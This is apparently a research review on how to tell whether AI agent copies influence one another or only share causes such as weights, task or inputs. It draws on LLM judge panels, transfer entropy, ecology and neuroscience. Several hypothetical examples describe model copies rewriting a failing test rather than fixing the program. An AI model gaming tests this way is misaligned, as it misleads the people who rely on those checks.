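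Another simulation gave each firm one job to fill and had twice as many applicants as jobs. Among the markets that used language models, those where every firm used the same model were the worst at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest, as the theory predicts. But firms did best when they used the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection of models, because their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found jobs did better under a single model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all firms used the same model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random. Random choice therefore favors people who can send many applications.

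Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against most objections, although Raghavan co-authored the 2021 theorem. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, however many algorithms the firms use. Even if firms share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one may be hired by another, since the runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left for the next. Critics reply that a single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 different algorithms are to share the bias. But if 90 lists each have a different person at the top, a candidate can be second on all of them and still get no job. Hedden and Raghavan also think that interviewing more people matters little if the same number are hired, and that discrimination may be easier to detect when one ranking determines the outcome.

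They accept that several independent algorithms can pick better candidates than one algorithm of the same quality, because the algorithms together contain more information. They reply that everyone could use a single ensemble, which combines the scores of all the algorithms and can do at least as well as the separate algorithms. They say it is unclear whether firms could build one in practice.

The argument from fixed numbers is convincing for jobs, where one person's loss is another's gain, but not for tasks in which every answer could be right. If ten copies all miss the same fault in a program, no other program benefits, and more varied reviewers might have caught the fault. The defense based on ensembles applies to such tasks, but combining models can add little if they make the same errors.

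### What panels of different judges are worth

Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and go with the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one short text follows from another. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. On a set of 1,000 questions, the mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 judges with independent errors. On two other sets, the equivalent number was 2.4 and 2.5. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 questions. On that first set, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two sets, the best judge was right more often than the majority.

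Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. The mean correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9.

To see how much of this came from difficulty, Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them and simulated judges who voted independently within each group. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between that figure and the real panel's accuracy. But the simulation measured difficulty for people, so if a question is easy for people and misleads every model, the method counts the models' joint error as unexplained dependence. The real judges voted separately,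 so none of the correlation came from communication. Kohli also estimated that panels of people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. That estimate assumes interchangeable annotators and used ten people per question, not nine.

Newer and more accurate models may be less independent still. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, began with five small open models, each given two prompts. These ten judges had a mean error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different developers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on the same kind of task, picking the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave an effective number of 1.4. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Much of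 that multiple reflects their accuracy. For a pair of judges with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula for H gives 7.4.

The most useful variety came from mixing strong models with weak ones. Errors of strong and weak judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding the five small models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But independence is of limited value when judges make many errors. The majority vote of this larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together.

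Ignoring the correlation can also produce false findings. Hossain and colleagues compared the correct answers with the rejected ones in repeated samples of 100 pairs. They analyzed each sample twice, once treating every vote as a separate observation and once treating each pair as a single observation. On one category of questions, 28% of the samples gave a statistically significant result only when the votes were treated as separate.

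These correlations are lower than the mean of 0.78 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found among copies of one model, but the studies used different questions. Hossain and colleagues compared the two cases directly. Two judges they trained from one model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with a mean of 0.24 for judges built on different models. In this comparison, changing the model removed about a third of the correlation.

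### Similarity passed on by distillation

Models from different companies can also be alike because one was trained on text the other produced, a practice called distillation. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in how models use tools such as a customer database. Agents that complete the same task have to take some of the same steps, so the researchers separated the tools that every successful model used from those that only some used. Without this separation, the measured agreement between models from different families was 12.2 percentage points higher on average.

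They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the choice of optional tools with habits such as checking a change after making it, Qwen's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72. Its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which it was not trained on, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On a cruder measure that compares the sequences of steps, Qwen moved closer to both models by almost the same amount, probably because it had become better at the task.

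Of the 18 commercial and open models compared, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those not made by Anthropic. It matched Sonnet 4.5's choice of optional tools 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.1 did. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that Kimi-K2 inherited habits from Claude. Nobody has confirmed that Kimi-K2 was trained on Claude's output, and both models could have learned the habits from similar material, but the similarity would come from training in either case.

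### Different models as a control group

Comparing copies that exchange messages with different models that don't communicate fails to isolate the copies' influence on one another, because the two groups differ in both communication and models. Suppose that copies agree on 90% of questions when they exchange messages and 86% when they don't, while different models without messages agree on 65%. Messages added 4 points of agreement among the copies. The gap between the communicating copies and the different models is 25 points, and the other 21 come from changing the models.

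Agreement above the chance rate in a mixed group doesn't prove interaction either, because the models still share the task and perhaps some of their training data.

Mixing models also changes the system being measured. A model may respond differently to a message written in its own style than to one from another model, and a group with one strong member may follow that member. The panel studies can't be used to estimate the size of these effects, because their judges voted without seeing one another's answers. A study of how copies of one model affect each other needs a control group made up of copies of that model, and a study of a mixed group needs a control group with the same model in each role.

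Comparing different models can still help show where a habit comes from. Suppose copies of several models each work alone on a program that fails a test. If a hundred copies of one model rewrite the test and the copies of the other models repair the program, the habit probably comes from the first model's weights. If the other models' copies rewrite the test as well, the cause is more likely to be the task or something common to the training of all the models.

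## Which measures of interaction are misled by non-communicating copies?

The common measures of interaction detect either statistical dependence between agents or increasing similarity between them. A shared cause can produce both, so copies that never communicate can score highly on all of these measures unless the researcher controls for what the copies have in common.

### Agreement and mutual information

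Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two copies do the same thing. In the earlier example, where each copy has a 0.9 chance of success on half the items and a 0.1 chance on the rest, two separate copies are both right or both wrong on 82% of items. A common correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the largest possible excess. If the researcher calculates chance agreement from the overall success rate of 50%, the corrected score is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64, which still looks like strong interaction. If the researcher calculates it item by item, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the corrected score is 0.

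Part of the shared cause may be a detail of the experiment. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups of agents had to agree on a name, with each group running copies of one of six models. Groups of every model agreed as early as the test could detect, and for the five models with full records, all of the first 20 interactions matched. But all the agents had seen the same ten names in the same order, and the software substituted the first name whenever it couldn't read a reply. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the groups still chose the same name, but most needed 75 to 129 interactions, up from 50, and one model needed many times more.

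Mutual information measures how much one output reveals about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

I(Y₁; Y₂) = Σ p(a, b) log₂[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of outputs a and b. It is zero if the outputs are independent. In the example, both copies are right with probability 0.41, both are wrong with probability 0.41, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.09, so the mutual information is about 0.32 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(Y₁; Y₂ | X), is the same quantity calculated separately for each value of X and then averaged. If X is the item, it is zero, because the copies are independent on every item.

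Estimating mutual information conditional on the item takes more data. If each copy answers each item once, the researcher has only one pair of outputs per item, and has to rerun the copies or group items of similar difficulty. Small samples also bias the estimate upward. With 20 paired flips of two independent fair coins, the estimate averages about 0.04 bits, although the true value is zero.

### A copy that appears to lead

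Lagged correlation compares one agent's output with another's at a later step. If agent A's changes regularly come before agent B's, A may be leading. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (Sattari, Basak and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers used such delays to infer a hierarchy of leaders in pigeon flocks.

A delay between two copies' reports can look like interaction when the copies read the same source at different speeds. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a feed publishes a 0 or a 1 at each step. Copy A reports each value immediately, while copy B has a slower connection and reports it one step later. Each copy is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and neither reads the other's reports.

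```
 signal at step t ----> A's report at step t
        \
         -------------> B's report at step t + 1
```

A and B report on different coin tosses at each step, so the correlation between their same-step reports is zero. But A's report matches B's next report 82% of the time, because both are right with probability 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.01. The lagged correlation is 0.64, and the lagged mutual information is again 0.32 bits.

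Transfer entropy was meant to improve on this. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it because lagged mutual information cannot tell information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or input. Transfer entropy measures how much A's past helps to predict B's next output for someone who already knows B's past. With one step of history it is

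T(A→B) = I(Bₜ₊₁; Aₜ | Bₜ).

In the example, B's last report concerns an earlier coin toss, so it doesn't help to predict B's next report, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Knowing A's last report reduces that uncertainty to 0.68 bits, so T(A→B) is about 0.32 bits. A's next report depends on a coin that the feed has not yet tossed, so B's reports can't help to predict it and T(B→A) is zero. A therefore appears to lead and B to follow, although neither affects the other. Including longer histories would not change either figure.

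Granger causality applies the same idea to the errors of a linear prediction. A Granger-causes B if adding A's past to B's own past makes the predictions of B more accurate. In the example, adding A's last report reduces the variance of the prediction error by 41%. When all the variables jointly follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, the two measures are equivalent, as *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proved. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) writes the one-step relation as

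T(A→B) = ½ log₂(error variance without A / error variance with A).

Granger causality can therefore mislead in the same way. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which looks for mutual influence in conversations between people and chatbots, warns that an unobserved common cause can produce Granger causality.

In general, if one source reaches two others with different delays, a pairwise analysis will falsely show information passing from the one it reaches first to the other, according to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), a review of these methods in neuroscience. Copies can also appear to interact when there is no delay. Suppose both copies report the current signal immediately but sometimes wrongly, and the signal keeps its previous value 90% of the time. Transfer entropy with one step of history is then about 0.05 bits in each direction, even though the copies don't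 communicate. Because B's last report may have been wrong, A's last report helps an observer work out what the signal was, and therefore what B will probably report next.

### Conditioning on the feed

If the log includes the feed, the researcher can condition on it, as Schreiber recommended for a known common driver. The measure becomes I(Bₜ₊₁; Aₜ | Bₜ, Sₜ), where Sₜ is the signal at step t. Given Sₜ, B repeats the signal with probability 0.9 whatever A reported, so the transfer entropy falls to zero. Conditioning instead on the signal at step t + 1, when B makes its report, leaves the transfer entropy at 0.32 bits, because B is reporting the earlier signal.

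The correction also fails if the log doesn't fully capture the shared cause. Suppose the log records the feed with 90% accuracy. Conditioning on that record reduces the transfer entropy from 0.32 to 0.09 bits rather than to zero, because the copies sometimes agree on a signal that the log recorded incorrectly. A longer log would only make the spurious link look more certain. In the simulations of *A comparative study of the robustness of frequency-domain connectivity measures* (2017), leaving out a common input produced more false positives as the recordings grew longer.

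Space physicists met this problem with magnetic storms and the shorter disturbances known as substorms. An earlier analysis had found information passing from substorms to storms. Runge, Balasis and colleagues repeated it with measurements of the solar wind, which drives both, in *Common solar wind drivers behind magnetic storm-magnetospheric substorm dependency* (2018). In the 2001 data, the link measured 0.035 on their scale after they allowed for the storms' own past. It fell to 0.009 when they added the vertical part of the solar wind's magnetic field and to 0.002 when they added its pressure, but was still statistically significant. It stopped being significant only when they added the wind's speed, so a researcher without that variable would have reported a real link.

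With language models, the missing variable could be a search result, a change to the instructions or an identifier in the prompt. Even a complete log may not contain enough data. Sattari and colleagues point out that the data needed grow exponentially with the number of agents a researcher conditions on. Long texts also seldom repeat exactly. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) avoids counting repeated texts by using a language model to estimate how much one user's posts help predict another's, given the second user's own history and everyone else's posts. This accounts for what people wrote in the thread, but not for a document that two copies read elsewhere. If both copies summarized that document, the first summary would help the model predict the second.

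### Prediction and flow

James, Barnett and Crutchfield argue in *Information Flows?* (2015) that transfer entropy should not be read as a flow of information, even when there is no hidden common cause. In their first example, adapted here to copies, copy A outputs 0 or 1 at random, and copy B repeats its own last output after a 0 from A and reverses it after a 1. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, the maximum possible. But neither A's output alone nor B's own past alone reveals anything about B's next output. Predicting it takes both, so James and colleagues think it is wrong to say the bit passed from A to B.

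Their second example shows the opposite error. A third copy, C, outputs 1 if the last outputs of A and B differed and 0 if they matched. The transfer entropies from A to C and from B to C are both zero, although A and B together determine C's output. Information that several sources provide only jointly is called synergy, and some tests for emergence, such as the one in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), are designed to detect it.

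This problem differs from the false leader because the influence in both examples is real, and the dispute is about where to attribute it. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. In that sense it is also correct in the feed example, since A's reports do help to predict B's. But this does not show that B would have acted differently if A had.

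Their critique also bears on the remedy, because conditioning on a variable can add dependence as well as remove it. Suppose two separate copies answer yes or no at random, and a grader records only whether the answers matched. The mutual information between the answers is zero, but given the grader's record it is 1 bit, since anyone who has the record and one answer can work out the other. Researchers should therefore condition on what acted on the copies, not on a score computed from their combined answers.

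A transfer entropy of zero doesn't rule out influence. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* gives the example of a cracked record that repeats the same few notes. The sound still causes activity in the listener's ear, but that activity is predictable from its own past, so the measured transfer is zero. Two copies that keep each other repeating one answer would also have zero transfer entropy.

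### Drift and convergence

Transfer entropy can produce false positives when two series both drift. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) tested it on simple learning programs that played two games. The study paired programs from separate runs, so neither could influence the other, and compared each pair's score with scores from randomly shuffled data. A sound test would have flagged about 5% of pairs, but this one flagged 100% in one game and 99.95% in the other. The programs chose at random at first and experimented less as they learned, so their choices had a trend. Shuffling removed that trend from one series but not the other.

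Conditioning on training time reduced the false-positive rate to 5.05% in one game and 8.55% in the other. Shuffling only within short blocks of time, which preserves the trend, gave rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. With four learners in the first game, every remedy still left too many false positives. These programs were not language models, but the outputs of language-model copies can drift in the same way.

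Convergence, a fall in the spread of a group's outputs over time, often serves as evidence of social influence. But copies can converge without communicating if each moves towards the same point. Suppose two copies hold numerical opinions, and in each round both move 10% of the way towards a value that the model favors. The distance between them shrinks by 10% per round, just as it would if each moved 5% of the way towards the other. Only the average may differ, because it drifts towards the favored value only in the first case. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) fits both effects at once to estimate how much each contributes.

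In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) measured how much opinions converged with and without discussion. Ten agents running one model began with different opinions on subsidies for electric cars and answered the same questionnaire for 20 rounds. Opinions ranged from −1 to 1, with an initial standard deviation of 0.47. The final values were as follows.

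| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | about 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | about 0.27 | +0.09 |

All four groups converged when they held discussions, but for different reasons. The Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion. Discussion kept the Claude Sonnet 5 agents further apart than they were without it. For GPT-4.1, the spread among agents fell by only 0.13 from start to end, half the difference that discussion made. The agents without discussion also wrote no statements, so some of the difference may come from writing statements rather than hearing others.

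In another condition, the agents had firmer personas, half on each side. Every Claude Opus 5 agent kept to its side when alone, but only 60% did so after discussion, so the same model's convergence was partly social in this condition. A group's final similarity is even weaker evidence of interaction, because copies may start out similar. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that AI agents' descriptions were more alike than people's before any interaction, and attributed this to the agents' common training.

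Reading the same growing document also makes copies converge. Suppose each copy's forecast is the average of its own first guess and the n entries in the document so far. Two copies whose first guesses are 10 points apart will make forecasts 10/(n + 1) points apart, or 1 point after nine entries. The researcher should condition only on entries that came from outside, since the copies can influence each other through any entries they wrote.

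In June 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI used a small public wiki to help one another, and De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied how they chose their wording. For 17 pairs of competing forms, they modeled the probability of writing form A as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where ρ is the share of form A already on the page. The constants μ_A and μ_B are the probabilities of writing each form when only the other is visible, which De Marzo and colleagues interpret as the model's own habit. For example, agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. The two constants added up to 0.28 on average for habits such as capitalization, but only 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki, which an agent was unlikely to produce without having seen them. The rest of the formula may not be pure copying,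 since agents on the same page were often doing the same task, whose instructions could have favored the same wording.

The scores in this table are for copies that never communicate, using the examples above.

| Measure | Score without communication | Conditioning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | Compare with the agreement expected on each item |
| Mutual information | 0.32 bits | The item |
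| Lagged correlation | 0.64 | The signal both copies reported, and any trend |
| Transfer entropy | 0.32 bits from A to B, zero from B to A | Every shared input, at the right delay, and any trend |
| Granger causality | 41% less error variance from A to B, none from B to A | The same as for transfer entropy |
| Convergence | Distance falls from 10 points to 1 | Each copy's movement when alone, and the outside entries it has read |

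## How do animal researchers separate a shared cue from influence?

A researcher can condition on a shared cause only after measuring it or finding a way to repeat it. Ecologists measure the weather and landscape that animals share. Neuroscientists present the same stimulus many times.

### The Moran effect

In 1924 the ecologist Charles Elton noticed that lemming populations seemed to rise and fall together over a large area. *A Simultaneous Test of Synchrony Causal Factors in Muskrat and Mink Fur* lists three explanations that ecologists have proposed for such synchrony. Animals may move between the populations, the populations may be linked through their predators and food, or they may share the same weather, which can synchronize them even if they exchange no animals. The third explanation is known as the Moran effect.

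The name comes from the statistician P. A. P. Moran, who studied the number of lynx that trappers caught in Canada's Mackenzie River district. Let xₜ be the logarithm of the catch in year t, measured from its average. The equation that Moran (1953), in *The Statistical Analysis of the Canadian Lynx Cycle*, fitted to the record is

xₜ = 1.4101 xₜ₋₁ − 0.7734 xₜ₋₂ + εₜ,

where εₜ is random. This equation produces waves about ten years long, although the random term has no cycle of its own. Moran also found that the catches were related to the weather, which is therefore probably part of the random term. If two districts follow this equation and have the same weather, their lynx will tend to peak in the same years, even though the weather has no ten-year cycle.

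A simpler model shows how strong the synchrony should be. Let x and y be the deviations of two populations from their averages. Each year, a fraction a of the deviation carries over and the weather adds something new:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + eₜ and yₜ₊₁ = a yₜ + fₜ.

Suppose the weather effects e and f each have variance s², have correlation r with each other, and are independent from year to year. The covariance C of the two populations is the same every year, so C = a²C + rs², which gives C = rs²/(1 − a²). By the same reasoning, each population's variance is s²/(1 − a²). Dividing the covariance by the variance shows that the correlation between the populations is r, the same as the correlation between their environments, whatever the value of a.

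The result depends on both populations responding in the same way. If one keeps 90% of its deviation from one time step to the next and the other keeps 50%, even identical weather produces a correlation of only 0.69 between them.

Movement of animals between populations can produce the same correlation as weather. In the table, both populations keep 90% of their deviation from one year to the next, and in the right-hand column they also exchange a tenth of their animals each year.

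| | No movement | 10% exchanged each year |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated weather | 0 | 0.43 |
| Weather correlation of 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

An ecologist can't tell from a correlation of 0.43 between two populations whether animals moved between them. Measuring the weather helps, because a population correlation well above the weather correlation suggests that something else links the populations. Distance is of limited help, because movement should make nearby populations more alike than distant ones, but so should weather, which is also more similar in nearby places.

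Changes over time can provide better evidence. *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* studied a butterfly that lives in scattered patches of habitat. The growth rates of its local populations became more synchronized as the weather in different places became more alike. Removing the trend over time and the effect of distance made the test stricter than a comparison of two rising lines. There were still signs of a link, although the estimate was uncertain.

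Adding up the separate effects of shared causes may give the wrong total, even when the list of causes is complete. *Insights Into Spatial Synchrony Enabled by Long‐Term Data* describes cases in which two environmental factors together produced more or less synchrony than they would have if they had acted independently. It compares the populations to children on swings, each pushed by a brother and a sister. How closely the children swing together depends on how well the brothers' pushes match across families, how well the sisters' pushes match, and how the brothers' pushes are timed relative to the sisters'.

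### Fitting habitat and social cues together

Shared surroundings can also explain why animals in a group take the same route. Baboons that all prefer roads will end up in a line along a road even if each ignores the others. Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues (2017), in *Habitat and social factors shape individual decisions and emergent group structure*, addressed this by including both habitat and social cues in one model. They recorded the GPS positions of 25 wild baboons from one troop in Kenya every second and analyzed 14 days of movement. They also photographed about two thirds of the area from a drone and built a three-dimensional map precise to about 5 cm.

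Their method, step selection, treats a walk as a series of choices. For each step of about 5 meters, they compared the place where the baboon went with other places it could have reached, given the usual lengths and turns of its steps. A model of this kind gives each place j a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all the available places).

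The score is a weighted sum of the place's features, with weights that the researchers estimate from the data. The habitat features included vegetation, slope, roads, animal paths and the direction of the troop's sleeping site. The social features were the share of the troop close to a place, the share visible from it, and the number of other baboons that had been there in the past four and a half minutes.

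Social and environmental features belong in the same model because a shared cue can look like influence. Suppose baboons repeatedly reach a fork where one branch is a road, sometimes the left and sometimes the right. Each takes the road with probability 0.8, regardless of what the others do. The second baboon then takes the same branch as the first 68% of the time, so a researcher using only social features would conclude that it tends to follow. Once the model includes the road, the first baboon's choice no longer helps predict the second's.

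In the real data, the model with both kinds of feature predicted held-out movements better than a model with either kind alone. The best-supported feature was the number of troop-mates that had recently passed through a place. The direction of the sleeping site came second, with baboons heading away from it in the morning and back in the evening. Roads mattered too, especially when a baboon was already on one. This ranking reflects how strong the evidence was for including each feature, not how much of the movement each feature caused.

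Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues also estimated how baboons weigh the two kinds of cue against each other. A baboon that started on a road was as likely to go to an off-road place as to stay on the road when three or four more troop-mates had recently passed through the off-road place.

Recent visits might have predicted movement only because baboons keep using ground that is easy to walk on, so the researchers added a feature for whether any other baboon had used the place at any time in the dataset. Recent use still ranked first as a predictor. It ranked well above the number of troop-mates nearby, so the baboons seemed to be doing more than staying close together.

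This control works for lasting cues but not for temporary ones. If fruit fell in one spot and lasted an hour, baboons could arrive one after another without following anyone, and the model would count their arrivals as social. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues consider food an unlikely explanation for their result, because the troop fed mainly on roots and fruit that were widely spread. They also consider whether baboons trample vegetation, making the route easier for those behind. That would still be influence, since one animal changes the ground and another responds to it, but they doubt that trampling explains the result, because existing animal paths had little effect. They also suggest that ground others have just crossed may be less likely to hide a leopard or a snake. Consistent with this, recent use mattered less in open country.

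### The shift predictor

Neuroscientists can repeat a shared cause, which gives them a control that the baboon study lacked. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. *Neuronal Spike Trains and Stochastic Point Processes* (Perkel, Gerstein and Moore, 1967) presents methods for testing whether two simultaneously recorded neurons fire independently, with and without a stimulus. The basic tool is the cross-correlogram, which counts how often one neuron fires at each delay before or after the other.

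A flash of light that excites both neurons will produce a peak in this count even if they have no connection. The usual correction, called the shift predictor, pairs the first neuron's response to one presentation of the stimulus with the second neuron's response to a different presentation. University of Pennsylvania's *Crosscorrelation* explains the procedure in steps:

1. Present the same stimulus many times and record both neurons.
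2. Compute the cross-correlogram from responses to the same presentation.
3. Shift one neuron's record by one or more presentations and compute it again.
4. Subtract the second result from the first at each delay.

The shift preserves each neuron's average response to the stimulus, and therefore the coincidences that the stimulus causes, but it breaks any link that acts within a single presentation. In the covariance formula, the subtraction removes the stimulus's contribution and leaves E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X)], the dependence that remains once the stimulus is fixed.

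Suppose the neurons' spikes coincide 28 times at some delay, and the shift predictor gives 20. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, a count of 28 or more occurs by chance about 5% of the time. Since a correlogram may contain a hundred such counts, the Pennsylvania guide recommends looking for several extreme counts in a row.

An excess that passes this test still doesn't prove that one neuron acts on the other. Aertsen and Gerstein distinguish between a shared stimulus, shared input from unrecorded neurons, and a direct connection. The shift predictor removes only the effect of the stimulus. Researchers often take a narrow peak to suggest a direct connection and a broad one to suggest shared input, but this is a rule of thumb. Even a peak at a delay may come from shared input that reaches one neuron later than the other, much as a slow feed made one copy appear to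 follow another.

The method also assumes that the neurons are in much the same state at every presentation, or trial. In *Correlated Neuronal Response*, Bair, Zohary and Koch show one pair whose responsiveness drifted together over nearly 100 trials, and another that was strongly correlated only within the same trial. The Pennsylvania guide gives the extreme case of two neurons that both die halfway through a 100-trial experiment. If each live neuron fires at a certain moment with probability 0.6, independently of the other, they coincide about 18 times in the 50 live trials. Averaging over all possible shifts often pairs a live neuron with a dead one, so the predictor is only about 9, and half of the coincidences look like a connection. A shift of a single trial would give nearly 18, because neighboring trials are almost always in the same state, but it wouldn't help if the shared state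 changed at every trial.

*Statistical Identification of Synchronous Spiking*, by Harrison, Amarasingham and Kass, describes a permutation test based on the same idea. The researcher keeps each trial's record whole and shuffles the order of trials separately for each neuron. If the trials are interchangeable and the neurons are independent, every pairing is equally likely. A significant result means that one of these assumptions is wrong, possibly because of slow waves of brain activity or badly aligned trials. To look for faster links, they recommend moving each spike at random within a short window, such as 20 milliseconds. This preserves slow changes in both neurons' activity but destroys any precise timing between them.

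### What changes for copies

Individual differences limit how closely a shared cue can align animals' behavior. If two animals' average responses to a cue X are m₁(X) and m₂(X), the cue can produce a covariance of at most √(Var m₁(X) × Var m₂(X)). Copies with the same instructions reach this limit because their average responses are identical. In the population model, such copies correspond to two populations that carry over exactly the same share of their deviation. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues fitted a separate model to each baboon to check that their findings held across individuals, but separate models for copies would differ only because of sampling error or differences in what the copies had read.

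Copies are easy to rerun, which makes up for this. A researcher who has saved a copy's weights and context can restart it from the same point without its companions, as long as they also restore any files or tools it uses. The restarted copies can then serve as a control group. Researchers can't repeat a baboon's morning without its troop, and observing it alone on another day is a poor substitute, since a lone baboon is more exposed to predators and may behave differently as a result.

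Researchers can also apply the shift predictor to agent logs by pairing outputs from different runs of the same task. Agreement due to the weights and the task remains in these pairs, so subtracting it leaves the dependence that arose within a run. As with neurons, this dependence may come from a shared cause that varies between runs. For example, the correction would not remove the correlation of 0.53 among copies that all rely on one search. Moving events within a short window is less promising for copies. It works for neurons because direct connections act within milliseconds, but a message left in a file can affect another copy seconds or days later.

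The analogy with a shared cue does not hold for the weights themselves. Rain, a road and a flash each occur at a particular time or place, so a researcher can compare times or places with and without them. The weights were fixed before any of the copies started, and they affect every step. In the baboon model, they would correspond to the coefficients that determine how strongly each cue counts, not to the cues. In Moran's equation, they would correspond to the coefficients 1.4101 and −0.7734, not to the weather.

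Adding the copies' shared weights to the statistical model as a feature wouldn't help, because a feature with the same value for every available choice multiplies the top and bottom of the probability formula by the same amount and cancels out. Researchers therefore can't estimate the effect of the weights from a log of identical copies, even though the weights affect every entry.

The times at which copies act also don't reveal when the shared cause took effect. Suppose ten copies work on the same failing program at different speeds, and the model tends to rewrite the test after its third failed repair. One copy rewrites the test at 10:05, another at 10:20, and the rest during the following hour, as if the idea had spread from the first. A researcher who thought to line up the copies by number of failed repairs would see that all ten rewrote the test at the same stage. The researcher could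 also restart one copy without the others, and it would still rewrite the test after its third failure.

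## What can be inferred from logs alone?

A researcher who has only a log can't rerun the copies without their companions, but can rearrange the log to estimate what a measure would score without interaction. Statisticians call the rearranged records surrogate data. The researcher computes a score, such as mutual information, on the real log and then on B randomly rearranged versions of it. If r of those versions score at least as high as the real log, the p-value is

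p = (r + 1) / (B + 1).

A small p-value means the real log contains some dependence that the rearrangement destroyed. To know what kind of dependence it is, the researcher has to know what the rearrangement keeps.

| Rearrangement | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle identities: in each round, deal the outputs out to the agents at random | Each round's set of outputs, and so the group's total | Lasting differences between agents, and each agent's continuity from round to round |
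| Shift agents in time: move each agent's record by a different number of rounds | Each agent's own sequence of outputs | All timing between agents, including simultaneous responses to a shared event |
| Pair agents from different runs with the same inputs | Agreement due to the weights, the task and the stage of the run | Influence within a run, and any shared cause that varies between runs |

Shifting one agent's record in time can make a shared cause look like interaction. If we remove the delay from the earlier example, two copies that each report the same feed of coin tosses with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of tosses. Shifting one record by a few steps lowers agreement to 50%, so the test shows a strong dependence even though neither copy reads the other's reports. Pairing copies from different runs, as the shift predictor does for neurons, avoids this error if both runs had the same feed,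 because those copies also agree on 82% of tosses.

### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, by Christoph Riedl, applies surrogate tests to copies that exchange no messages. In each round, ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the picks add up to a hidden number. Each agent sees only its own earlier picks and whether the group's total was too high or too low. It doesn't know how many other agents there are.

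Copies that all make the same guesses usually fail at this game. Each agent's instructions were to guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback had left open. If the hidden number is 73, ten copies following this rule exactly will all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8. They are then stuck, because ten 7s make 70 and ten 8s make 80. Seven 7s and three 8s would make 73, but the copies would have to guess differently from each other. Random sampling helps. In 7,150 preliminary games, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%.

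The main experiment used GPT-4.1 at temperature 1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the instructions. The persona prompt also gave each agent a different character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt, named after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds, included the personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

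Riedl looked for synergy, the information that several agents provide only jointly. Let X_k,t be agent k's guess in round t minus an equal share of the hidden number, and let V_t be the group's error, which is the sum of these deviations. What he calls the practical criterion is

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+1),

with the sum running over the agents. It is positive when the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. The sum counts information that several agents share more than once, so S can be negative even in a group with synergy.

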